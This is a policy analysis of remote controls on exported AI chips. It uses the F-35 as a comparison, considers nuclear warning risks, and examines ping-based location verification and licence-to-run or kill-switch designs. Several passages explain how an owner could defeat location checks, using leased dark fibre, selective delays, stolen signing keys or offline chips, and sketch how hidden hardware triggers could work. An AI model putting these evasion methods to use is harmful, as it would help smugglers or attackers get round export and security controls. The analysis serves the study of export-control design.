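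Buyers also depend on the United States for data. Air forces use the F-35 programme's cloud-based network, ALIS, to order parts and to load information onto the jets before each mission. A successor called ODIN is gradually replacing it. The information includes "mission data files", which help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and choose the route where those radars are least likely to detect it. Specialists at US facilities program and test these files for most foreign customers. The customers pay for the work, but US policy does not let them run independent tests outside the United States. Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory, and the United States refused in 2009.

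If Washington stopped supporting a country's F-35s, they would probably keep flying for a while. Its air force could use up its stock of spares and then take parts from some jets to repair others. Meanwhile, the mission data would go out of date, making the remaining aircraft easier to detect and shoot down. An expert told Fortune that even delays to US-controlled upgrades could have a serious effect (*Trump's trade war could claim a new victim*, 2025). The fleet already performs poorly with normal support, so it has little margin for disruption. Congressional auditors found that only 25 per cent of F-35s could perform all their missions in fiscal 2025 (Scanlon, *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds*, 2026).

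F-35 buyers can get very different terms from the United States. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the programme, mainly because Turkey had bought Russian air-defence missiles, and withheld jets and equipment that Turkey had already paid for. Israel negotiated the right to operate its F-35s outside the American network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, although it still needs spare parts from abroad. Israel's exception suggests that the United States can give a trusted buyer much more independence.

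Some buyers hope they could break the American software controls in an emergency. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said in a radio interview that "you can jailbreak an F-35", meaning that its owner could get around the maker's restrictions as people do with an iPhone. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be 'Jailbroken'* (2026) noted that outsiders could not verify this. A follow-up on the same site, *No, You Can't Just 'Jailbreak' the F-35* (2026), argued that the jet's cryptography and its need for continued support set strict limits. Tuinman gave no details, so his remark is weak evidence that an owner could bypass the controls, and an owner who did replace the software would still need parts.

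Justin Bronk, an air-power researcher at the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a case for buying the F-35 anyway. In RUSI's *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps*, he agrees that a cut-off of parts, software and data could eventually ground a fleet. But he argues that this would mean the United States was actively trying to stop an ally from defending itself. Almost every European NATO member would then have much bigger problems than its F-35s, because these countries rely on American forces to destroy enemy air defences, run command networks and resupply munitions. Bronk advises them to fill those gaps first and to keep buying American systems where no good alternative exists.

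This is persuasive for a country that expects to fight beside the United States, but much less so for one that expects to fight alone or over something Washington wants it to give up. China is the extreme case. China Military Online's *Purchases of US-made fighter jets highlight Europe's defense autonomy dilemma* (2026) warned that the F-35's source code and key technologies remain under American control even though Europeans help build it.

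AI chips depend less on continuing support than a stealth fighter does. A server does not need new threat data before each job, and a chip can run the same software for years. If the maker withdrew its support, the owner would lose security fixes, new features and replacements for worn-out hardware, but the machines would probably decline slowly. An armed force could prepare for that by stocking spare chips. The F-35 argument about support therefore applies only loosely to AI chips, although a licence-to-run would make the comparison much closer.

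### Military concerns and digital sovereignty

In these disputes, European defence officials have discussed their dependence on American jets and satellites, not AI chips. Switzerland's defence department, writing about fighter jets, said that it seeks as much autonomy as possible in its weapons, but that complete independence would require it to develop every system and component at home, which it did not consider realistic. The same reasoning would apply to AI chips, since few countries can make advanced ones.

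Satellites are a closer comparison to computing because they deliver a service. Ruitenberg (2026) reported in *Europe's push to reduce US reliance is reshaping the defense space market* that American restrictions on access to satellite data during recent crises have pushed European countries to build their own systems. Ruitenberg (2026) also reported, in *European NATO nations reduce reliance on US arms imports*, that European governments were spending more of their defence money in South Korea, France and Israel. Price and delivery times may explain part of that shift, so it is a rough measure of distrust.

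This section covers statements and decisions about military use. Much of the European debate about American technology concerns "digital sovereignty", a loose term for keeping a country's data and computing under its own control. Governments may want that to protect citizens' privacy, support local companies or limit the reach of foreign courts. A minister's call for a European cloud for those reasons is not evidence that the armed forces expect the US government to shut down their chips.

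The distinction matters even more for the Gulf states and India. The United States could disapprove of their actions in a conflict without being their enemy, and Bronk's reply would have less force for India, which does not belong to an American-led alliance. Their armed forces would therefore have good reason to want control over any AI computing they used in war. This is an inference from their position, since European remarks about fighters and a government's plans for commercial data centres don't show what Gulf or Indian commanders think about American AI chips.

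Aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia said in OPB's *The F-35 could be a casualty of Trump's soured relations with Europe* (2025) that even if the F-35 kill switch is a myth, the rumours probably show an absence of trust. The same may be true of AI chips. A supplier that disproved one rumour would still face customers who doubted its government's intentions.

### American forces as buyers

The Pentagon worried about hidden functions in chips long before Beijing complained about the H20. Adee described its concern that much chip production had moved abroad and that it no longer controlled who made its components. Estimates of the number of chips in a single F-35 ranged from several hundred to more than a thousand, and their origins were not always easy to trace. In January 2008 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, sent three contractors test chips with hidden malicious circuits and gave them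 until the end of May to find as many of the circuits as they could. The exercise was part of a three-year programme called Trust in Integrated Circuits.

American forces buy data-centre GPUs from the same families that Nvidia exports, so a disabling function could endanger them too. If a later rule required exported chips to have one, a maker might find it cheaper to produce a single design for all customers and activate the function only in exports. American military computers would then contain an inactive kill switch that an attacker might be able to turn on.

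The ProASIC3 is a reasonable warning because a circuit that engineers wanted for factory use remained in chips that customers used for critical work. Reber's warning that kill switches would be a gift to hackers is also strongest on this point, since American officials could not dismiss it as a foreign buyer's problem. A maker could reduce the danger by permanently disconnecting the circuit or leaving it out of chips for the American market, though separate versions would cost more. The objection hardly applies to site audits, which add nothing to the chip.

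The Pentagon has expressed a similar fear about an American software supplier. It told a court in March 2026 that the AI company Anthropic could "attempt to disable its technology" during combat, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic replied in April that it had no kill switch for models the Pentagon had already deployed, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

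### Nuclear command

Nuclear command systems help leaders detect an attack, choose a response and pass orders to their forces. None of the public sources on the cases above shows such a system relying on exported AI chips. This is only weak evidence that none do, because governments keep most details of these systems secret. The danger is hypothetical, but it deserves attention because a mistake could be catastrophic.

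An AI system might search satellite and radar data for signs of a missile launch. If it stopped during a crisis, leaders could lose some of the few minutes they have to decide whether an attack is under way. The failure could also look like the beginning of an attack, because a country planning a surprise attack would have good reason to blind its opponent first. Leaders might respond by putting missiles on higher alert, moving them or giving local commanders more authority to fire, and any of these steps could alarm the other side.

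Losing a planning tool, which might match weapons to targets or recalculate plans after some forces had been destroyed, would probably be less urgent. Commanders could fall back on earlier plans, although these might no longer fit the situation. A leader who expected to lose the ability to plan a response might feel pressure to act sooner.

An ordinary fault could cause some of the same trouble. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip at the US air defence headquarters produced false warnings that Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers then concluded that the alarm was false because the warning sensors showed no attack. They had no reason to suspect that the chip's supplier had caused it. If a warning system with chips from a rival country failed, its engineers would also have to consider sabotage, and they might not be able to rule it out in time because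 they could not read all of the firmware.

The supplier's government could deny responsibility, but few would believe it in a crisis. In the Starshield case, the public explanation changed from a malfunction to a deliberate restriction within ten days, even though the countries involved were on the same side. A licence-to-run would make the problem worse, because a network fault that prevented renewal could look exactly like a refusal to renew.

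A rational supplier would have strong reasons never to interfere with another country's nuclear warning system, since doing so might provoke the launch it feared. That should reassure a buyer somewhat, but the buyer could still suspect the supplier after an accident. A nuclear power would be safer keeping a rival country's AI chips out of any system that launch decisions depend on, or at least maintaining a separate warning system on different hardware. If the AI chips then failed, commanders would have less help but could still check whether missiles were coming.

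## How a chip's location is checked and what the check reveals

A location check is the control that Congress has come closest to requiring, and Nvidia now imposes it on some customers, though military buyers fear a shutdown most. Before accepting a location check, a defence ministry would want to know how it works, how easily someone could cheat it and what its operators learn from it.

The leading proposals for checking a chip's location measure how long a message takes to travel, because satellite positioning and internet addresses are unreliable. Satellite positioning can place a device to within 3 to 100 metres, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. But an ordinary receiver cannot tell a genuine satellite signal from a good imitation, and researchers have built equipment for about $200 that fakes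 one. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls. Internet addresses can mislead too, because a chip's owner can route traffic through a computer in another country.

### Timing a signed reply

In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a new random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The server checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from that chip, and records how long the exchange took.

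The random number prevents an owner from replaying an old reply. Nobody can predict the number, so the chip cannot sign it in advance. The message has to travel to wherever the key is and back, and it cannot travel faster than light.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. The exchange covers the distance twice, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the greatest possible distance *d* between the chip and the server is:

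*d* = (200 × *t*) ÷ 2 = 100*t* kilometres

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore in 2 milliseconds is within 200 km of it. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 38 milliseconds to respond, even over a perfectly straight cable with no equipment along the way.

An owner can easily slow a chip's reply by holding it back or sending it on a detour. The server would then calculate a larger maximum distance, and the chip could seem farther away than it is. To make the chip seem nearer, the owner would have to speed up the reply, which the speed of light limits. This helps export control because a smuggler with a chip in Shanghai needs it to seem close to Singapore. A slow reply leaves smuggling possible but does not prove it.

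The formula treats all elapsed time as travel time, so any other delay makes the result less precise. If a chip took 5 milliseconds to compute its signature, the maximum distance would grow by 500 km. The server's operator could subtract the usual signing time, but then an attacker who found a way to sign faster could keep the chip farther away than the calculated maximum.

An unsigned implementation plan with the same title as the IAPS study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes the procedure in more detail. Most AI chips cannot manage an internet connection, so the server's ordinary processor has to relay the signed messages. The owner also has to open the firewall, which would normally block them. Once the chip has reached one landmark server, that server passes the chip's address to others nearby. Each landmark typically measures the response time about 20 times and keeps the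 shortest result, because congestion can only add time. The plan recommends repeating the process over hours or days before flagging a chip as suspicious.

### How precise the answer is

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are 7,500 km apart. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. A reply that took 356 milliseconds could, by the formula, have come from anywhere on Earth.

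IAPS tested the idea with real network delays from two cities to a landmark server in Osaka. The round trip from Tokyo took 9.33 milliseconds, which put the maximum distance at 933 km. That excluded China, though not, strictly speaking, North Korea. The round trip from Shanghai took 48.48 milliseconds, for a maximum of 4,848 km. A regulator could clear the Tokyo chip but would have to investigate the Shanghai one.

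The Tokyo result assumes that the message travelled through fibre. Radio and laser links through air or space can be about 50% faster, so a very determined attacker might beat the fibre limit. A regulator could guard against this by using the speed of light in a vacuum, but the maximum distance for the Tokyo chip would then grow to about 1,400 km, which reaches into north-eastern China, so the honest owner in Tokyo would fail the check. IAPS thought that the stricter assumption might cause such failures in more than half of cases.

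Engineers can locate a chip more precisely by combining measurements from several servers and studying how long messages normally take between known places. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a method that uses past measurements to map the chip's likely positions around each server, then picks the location that best fits all the maps. The unsigned plan cites academic work that located computers to within about 100 km, using 80 landmark servers in Europe and 450 in the United States.

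This precision depends on how traffic normally behaves, which makes cheating easier. An owner who leases "dark fibre", a private cable free of ordinary traffic, can send replies unusually fast and make the chip seem nearer than it is. IAPS estimated that a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Even with a private line, the chip would have to be within the simple limit of 100*t* kilometres. An attacker can also distort a position worked out from several servers by slowing the replies to only some of them. In one experiment that IAPS cites, attackers used added delay to shift a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection.

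The check is therefore much better at showing that a chip is not in China than at showing which city it is in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible but relatively imprecise.

### CSET's comparison of the methods

The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. It judges each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. These mean, roughly, that an outsider can confirm the result, the result places the chip closely enough, the method resists cheating, and it works repeatedly.

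By these criteria, CSET found ping-based checks and physical inspections the most feasible methods. It considered ping-based checks more robust than other geolocation techniques, inventory software, video inspections and "mail-in" inspections, in which an owner sends a chip away to be examined. Ping-based checks also cost less than physical visits and scale better as the number of chips grows. CSET recommended a central ping-based system, with inspectors visiting sites to follow up suspicious results. CSET's *export controls* page summarises a separate cost-benefit analysis that reached the same conclusion, with only a small number of inspections.

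A second study from that month, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), rated methods that could be in use within about a year.

| Method | What happens | Main weakness | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Auditors trace a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Forged papers and shell companies | Low |
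| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit and compare serial numbers with records | High cost; owners can stage dummy servers | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Auditors watch a live feed from the data centre | AI-generated video | Medium |
| Guided video tour | Staff carry a camera wherever the auditor tells them | AI-generated video, though unexpected instructions make it harder | Medium |
| Random return request | The owner ships a named chip to a US embassy or similar office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours | Swapped serial numbers; embassies need trained staff and storage | High |
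| Ping-based check | Landmark servers time the chip's signed replies | No view of chips in transit, in storage or offline | High |

The studies differ most on returning chips by post, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly as a ping-based check. They argue that it would disrupt owners very little, because data centres already replace faulty chips. Staff at one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of 1,056 advanced Nvidia GPUs a year. CSET's preference for pings still seems right for routine use, since a server can check thousands of chips in the time it takes to post one.

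CSET described the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and would need at most a few dozen landmark servers to cover the world. Avellar and Grunewald estimate up to $1 million for the firmware alone and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. A denser server network would explain much of the increase, and the academic tests suggest that a precise system would need one.

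Even the higher figure is small compared with the smuggling trade that location checks would police. In the smuggling case involving 600 servers worth $170 million, $12.5 million would have bought about 44 of them. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with Feldgoise, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. But the estimates for firmware and servers leave out much of the work, because owners also have to adjust their networks and someone has to investigate the chips that fail the check.

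CSET gives location verification qualified support. It expects the checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, a more modest claim than some supporters of the Chip Security Act make. It also warns that the mechanisms have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention and reduce their net value. It therefore advises regulators to let companies choose their own method at first. After a trial period, BIS could require whichever approach worked best or keep the rules flexible.

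CSET also wants a single body to know where each chip should be, even after several resales, and to report any chip that is elsewhere. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect their reports. A chipmaker that ran the checks would be looking for evidence against its own customers. Nvidia is in that position with its Fleet Intelligence software.

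Whoever runs the landmark servers also has to defend them, because an attacker who took one over could make it report false times without touching the chip or the network. IAPS cites research in which control of a third of the servers moved a computer's apparent position by about 700 km.

### Tests on real chips

Engineers have tried ping-based checks on AI chips, but mostly in simple forms. Avellar and Grunewald describe a successful prototype on Nvidia's H100 as "rudimentary". The 100 km accuracy figures come from tests on other kinds of computers. An AI chip behind a data centre's firewall and relay processor may respond less predictably.

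A test in May 2026 dealt with the secret key that a chip uses to sign its replies. If someone extracted that key, an ordinary computer near the landmark server could sign the replies while the chip itself worked in another country. The timing would be genuine, because the message would travel only to the computer holding the stolen key.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to identify chips without relying on a key. Their program makes the processing units inside a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and records the order in which they reach it. That order differs from chip to chip because manufacturing leaves tiny physical differences between chips of the same model. The server sends a random "seed" that changes the conditions of the race, so an owner cannot simply replay an earlier result.

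Researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times per seed on each chip, using two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs to register the chip and the other two to test whether they could recognise it. From a single test run, they identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they identified every chip.

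This result is promising, but the program is not yet suitable for measuring distance. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a ping-based check depends on milliseconds. The server would have to subtract the expected running time, and an attacker who made the program run 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that faster execution could defeat the check. They also say they would need to test many more chips and show that the fingerprints survive transport and temperature changes, and that nobody can simulate a chip well enough to forge its fingerprint.

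### Where the check fails

Even if everything works properly, it is difficult to tell which side of a border a chip is on. Kaliningrad is only about 100 km from Gdansk, so a server in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad only if the chip replied in less than 1 millisecond. A small delay inside the data centre could use up that time. More landmark servers near the border would help, but a hostile country's agents may be able to reach them more easily the closer they are to that country.

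Stolen keys are a more fundamental problem, because they let an attacker send a forged reply from the right place that looks exactly like a genuine one. The Decoder reported that Nvidia's location software uses the GPU's confidential-computing features. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design these features to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. An attacker might recover a key with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope. That work is slow and specialised, and a smuggler would have to repeat it for every chip because each has its own key. A software flaw that exposed many keys at once would be much more dangerous.

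A chip cannot reply to a location check while it is offline, such as on a ship or in a warehouse. A smuggler can keep a chip offline permanently, and the check can then catch the smuggler only if a regulator has a list of exported chips and investigates those that do not reply.

A reply shows only where a chip was when it answered. A chip that answers from Singapore at noon could be on a plane to China that afternoon. Frequent checks would reveal its absence sooner but would not return the chip.

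These limits matter less for large commercial smugglers than for governments. A reseller moving thousands of chips has to cheat every time and may make a mistake. IAPS expected the system to deter companies that fear discovery, but not to stop a state that has the resources to attack it and little concern about being caught. A Chinese military laboratory belongs in the second group.

### What the operator of the servers learns

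The operator of the landmark servers learns from a basic check which chip replied, when, from what internet address and within what distance. If the operator has a register of buyers, it can also connect the chip to an owner. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is right that the check would not reveal what models a chip is training, what data it is processing or what computations it is running. The message contains only a random number and a signature, and neither depends on the owner's work.

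An owner who wants to verify that nothing else leaves the building can record every message, because the server's processor relays them, and confirm that none is longer than it should be. A dishonest maker could still hide a few bits of information in the signature, since some common signature schemes include a random component that the owner can't check. This would be far too slow for copying a model, but it could signal something simple, such as whether the chip was busy.

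The Fund also argues that companies such as Nvidia already collect operational data, including power use and temperature, that is much more invasive than a location. This is a fair reply to a commercial customer who shares such data, but an armed force can refuse to share it, and may well do so. A compulsory location check would then be a new disclosure.

The most sensitive fact a location check reveals may be that the chips exist. If 5,000 chips registered to a defence contractor began responding to checks from one network, the operator would know that the contractor had built a large AI facility, even if its government had never announced it. IAPS noted that regulators could use location data to find large groups of chips and roughly estimate the size of the model they were training. It thought this would require positions accurate to a few kilometres. A shared internet address or an entry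 in the register could allow the same inference without that precision.

Repeated checks also create a record of when a chip replies. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that location verification can show when a chip is in use as well as where. However, a reply shows only that a chip is on and able to connect. If a whole group of chips stopped replying on the same night, an intelligence analyst would want to know why, particularly during a crisis, because someone might have moved them or taken the site offline for secret work.

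Even a position accurate only to within 100 km could help someone find the chips. A circle with that radius covers about 31,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Belgium, but few buildings in such an area have the power supply and cooling for thousands of AI chips, and satellites can photograph them. Armed forces have had trouble with this kind of inference before. In January 2018, observers noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases because soldiers had recorded their runs, even though the map didn't include the soldiers' names or what they were doing there.

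This risk is greater for an American ally than for the PLA. The timing check would locate a chip in Tokyo fairly well, but a check from a server in Osaka would show only that a chip in Shanghai could be almost anywhere in China. A closer estimate would require landmark servers inside China. Beijing would be unlikely to allow them, and IAPS warned that the PLA could tamper with them. A Chinese military laboratory could also refuse to open its firewall. The CAC therefore has more reason to fear that Washington could learn a chip exists or see its internet address than that Washington could locate a secret laboratory from reply times alone.

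A foreign defence ministry that did take part would have to consider who kept the records. CSET's proposal for a third party certified by BIS addresses American worries about chipmakers, but the ministry would hardly see a company that needs Washington's approval as neutral. If the ministry ran the servers itself, BIS would have little reason to trust the results. As a compromise, an organisation that both governments accepted could run the servers, tell BIS only whether each chip had passed, and delete the times and addresses. The organisation would still see the information briefly, so both sides would need to trust it.

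A ministry that kept its chips offline would probably have to accept inspections instead. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the owner provide a list of serial numbers and a plan of the facility before a site visit. Inspectors would then take photographs marked with the time and location and upload them to a database that BIS manages. Sending randomly chosen chips to an embassy would keep inspectors off the site, but security officers might not want hardware from a classified system to leave the building.

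## How a chip could be disabled from afar, and what a buyer can do about it

A chip that fails a location check keeps working. To stop it, someone would have to build in a disabling function before delivery or change the chip's behaviour after the buyer installs it. The main methods differ in who controls them and whether the chip has to be in contact with the outside world.

| Route | Who holds the key | Must the chip be in contact? | Status for AI chips |
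|---|---|---|---|
| Network command | Whoever can sign commands the chip accepts, probably the maker or a government | Yes, when the command arrives | Proposed; no public evidence of it in Nvidia's chips |
| Licence-to-run that expires | The licence issuer, either the maker or a regulator | Only to renew, and a courier can carry the renewal | Proposed in detail |
| Firmware that refuses to start | The maker, which signs the firmware | No, once the owner has installed it | Refusal of unsigned firmware exists; refusal over location or licence is a proposal |
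| Withheld updates or drivers | The maker | No | Known to be possible, but slow |
| Hidden trigger set before delivery | Whoever planted it; a timer needs no key | No | Suspected only |

### Commands, firmware and updates

A chip that obeyed shutdown commands would need a way to reject forged ones. It could check their signatures, as it already does for firmware. But the owner controls the chip's network connection and can block any stop signal, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper concludes that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires. This applies to an owner who expects the signal, but one who suspects nothing would leave the connection open, so a network command is better suited to a secret attack than to an openly declared export control.

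A command could also slow a chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* describes simulations of an Nvidia A100 with adjustable limits on its memory system. Cutting one memory cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80 per cent while a language model was reading a prompt. Making the same cache respond eight times more slowly had a similar effect while the model was writing its answer. Performance settled at the new level within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. The researchers want to restrain dangerous AI systems and have not proposed the limits for export control. But a military user would have particular trouble with such a slowdown, because a system that takes five times as long to answer may just look overloaded.

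Firmware could also disable a chip automatically, without a remote command. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes firmware that deactivates or limits a chip that moves to an unauthorised area. The chip would need a way to determine its location, such as a landmark server. The maker would also have to get the owner to install the firmware, and the owner might then be unable to remove it. Chips such as the H100 have "rollback protection", a counter that records the oldest acceptable firmware version and can only go up. It stops attackers from reloading a version with known flaws, but it can also stop an owner from undoing an update. A cautious owner would therefore try each update on a few machines first.

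If the maker withholds updates, existing chips keep working but gradually become outdated. Some proposals would make withholding updates much more serious. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a chip could stop working unless its owner installed firmware updates regularly, perhaps every three months. The security module that CNAS proposed would likewise leave users "no choice but to update" when someone found a flaw. The owner could then no longer rely on a version it had already tested, and withholding an update would have the same effect as refusing to renew a licence.

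A hidden trigger is the method that buyers can do least about, but it is also awkward for the attacker. An attacker who sets a timer has to choose the date years before knowing when a war will start, and an early failure would expose the scheme. The attacker could instead have every official update secretly reset the timer, so that chips failed only after the supplier stopped updating them. Another option would be a circuit that disabled the chip when a particular pattern appeared in its data. A chip that analysed satellite photographs might then receive its trigger in a photograph, although the pattern would have to survive compression and resizing.

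### How a licence-to-run works

In January 2024, two American think tanks published proposals for chips that would need a current licence to work normally. CNAS compared its licence to the renewable product keys that unlock commercial software, with either the manufacturer or a regulator issuing the renewals. RAND called its version "offline licensing" because the chip would check the licence itself, without contacting a server. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a chip under the RAND scheme would drop to 1 per cent of its performance when the licence expired.

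The researcher James Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that a maker could deliver as a firmware update:

1. At start-up, the chip checks that its firmware has the maker's signature.
2. It looks in its memory for an unused licence, a small file that contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles.
3. It checks that the regulator signed the licence, that the identity number matches its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
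4. It permanently records the licence number and starts work, subtracting each clock cycle from the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, it looks for another licence. If it finds none, it stops computing.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, would use them up in just under seven days. The issuer could therefore stop the chip within a week by withholding new licences, unless the owner had others stored.

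Two organisations would have power over the chip. The regulator would sign the licences, and the maker would sign the firmware that contains the regulator's public key. Petrie would not let chipmakers decide who gets a licence, because they have a commercial interest in the decision, but would let them distribute licences that the regulator had approved.

The chip's memory would limit how short the licences could be. To stop an owner from reusing a licence, the chip could burn a microscopic fuse for each one, but it might have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days on average. Longer licences would give the buyer more time to respond if a renewal were refused.

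In 2024 Petrie estimated that engineers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. He judged from public documents that the H100 already had the essential security features. For chips already sold, he suggested that governments could compel owners to install the update, or offer favourable treatment in future purchases to those who did. A lawful buyer could therefore face a licence requirement that did not exist when it bought the chips.

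A well-equipped owner might defeat this version by tampering with the hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" throughout the chip, each controlling an essential operation. Each block would generate a random number and send it to the issuer, who would sign a licence valid only for that number. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a per cent of an H100.

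Petrie and colleagues would put the licence check in a separate "guarantee processor", which sits between the AI chip and the outside world in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor could apply many rules, such as requiring a licence only for very large training runs, or for any use at all. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the second option is in effect a remote off-switch. A companion report by Petrie and Aarne (2025), *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, considers building such controls into the chip, retrofitting them, or adding them through firmware or software.

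No AI chip on sale is publicly known to need a renewable licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists off-switches and remote disablement among ideas that still need research and have no working prototypes. RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, which let owners of some server processors pay to unlock extra features. The resemblance is limited because those processors did ordinary work without the paid upgrade. TechSpot reported that Intel had archived the project's software in November 2025 and no longer planned to support it.

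A licence-to-run also makes the buyer depend on the issuer to keep its signing keys safe. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, all the licensed chips would eventually stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping backup copies in several places, but in a war those places would be targets. A country could lose the use of its chips because an enemy had attacked its supplier, even if the supplier wanted to help. Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, so a buyer's intelligence service would have a strong reason to try to steal them.

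### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has openly restricted its own GPUs before. In early 2021, people were buying up graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency then earned by doing repetitive calculations. That February, Nvidia released a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, with a driver that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed without slowing games. Nvidia said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the firmware and the chip would prevent users from removing the limit. In May, it extended the limit to newly made cards of several other models, but not to cards customers already owned.

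In March 2021 Nvidia released a test driver that mistakenly removed the limit for some users. Programmers then wrote mining software that recovered most of the lost speed, and by May 2022 all of it. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia lifted the limit with a new driver the following month.

The episode is good evidence that Nvidia can build a restriction into the driver, firmware and hardware together, and later remove it with an update. The restriction worked without any contact with Nvidia. Petrie thinks offline licensing would probably be simpler to build, because the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. But the episode does little to show that a secret kill switch exists, because Nvidia announced the limit, which slowed only one activity and could not target a particular owner.

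The miners who got around the limit knew what they were looking for and could see immediately whether a change had worked. An owner looking for a function that has never activated has neither advantage, so the miners' success may offer a military buyer only limited reassurance.

### Whether a location check leads to a kill switch

The CAC's complaint covered both tracking and remote shutdown. The two share several parts, but a shutdown also needs some that a location check does not.

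| Part | Ping-based location check | Licence-to-run |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identity in each chip | Needed, with a secret key to sign replies | Needed in Petrie's 2024 design, so that one licence cannot serve many chips |
| Signed firmware with rollback protection | Makes cheating harder | Needed if the licence check is in firmware |
| Attestation | Shows that the chip and its firmware are genuine | Shows that the owner has installed the licensing firmware |
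| Landmark servers | Needed | Needed only if the licence depends on location |
| Licence issuer's public key in the chip or firmware | Not needed | Needed |
| Usage counter and a way to prevent reuse of licences | Not needed | Needed |
| Rule that stops or slows the chip | Not needed | Needed |

In a location check, the chip signs a message for someone else to verify. With a licence-to-run, the chip instead verifies a message that someone else has signed, and acts on the result. The maker of a chip like the H100 could probably add the missing parts in firmware within months, so it is technically fair to claim that a kill switch would need little further development.

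However, a licence requirement is almost as easy to add without a location check, because Nvidia's chips already have signed firmware, rollback protection and attestation. If a buyer refused the location check, Nvidia could still add the requirement in an update, but only if the buyer installed it.

A compulsory check could make the step easier politically and administratively. Owners would already have opened their firewalls, a register might link each chip to its owner, and officials would have experience imposing technical conditions on exports. CNAS saw an advantage in preparing early, writing in 2024 that once powerful chips had the necessary security features, governments would not have to use those features immediately but could respond quickly to new developments. A foreign buyer could reasonably see that readiness as a threat.

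Some proposals combine location tracking with remote disabling. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments require new AI chips to prove their location in order to function, and Foster's planned bill would let the authorities lock a chip in an embargoed country. In one such design, the chip would contact a landmark server and restrict itself if it got no answer. Petrie and colleagues warn that the server's operator could then shut down a particular chip by not answering it. They suggest letting chips accept answers from several countries' servers, or making the chips' messages anonymous. But an operator could refuse to answer anonymous chips.

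The claim is much weaker for checks that add nothing to the chip, such as site audits. It is also fairly weak for the current version of Fleet Intelligence, which an owner can delete without stopping the GPU.

### An air-gapped military cluster

A defence ministry can guard against remote shutdown by running its AI chips on a network with no outside connection, known as an air gap. This works well against network commands, but an attacker could still get a command in through an insider or an infected storage device. Such an attack is difficult but possible. Around 2010, the Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control systems were not on the internet. An air gap also blocks location pings, which is harmless unless the chips must pass a location check to keep running.

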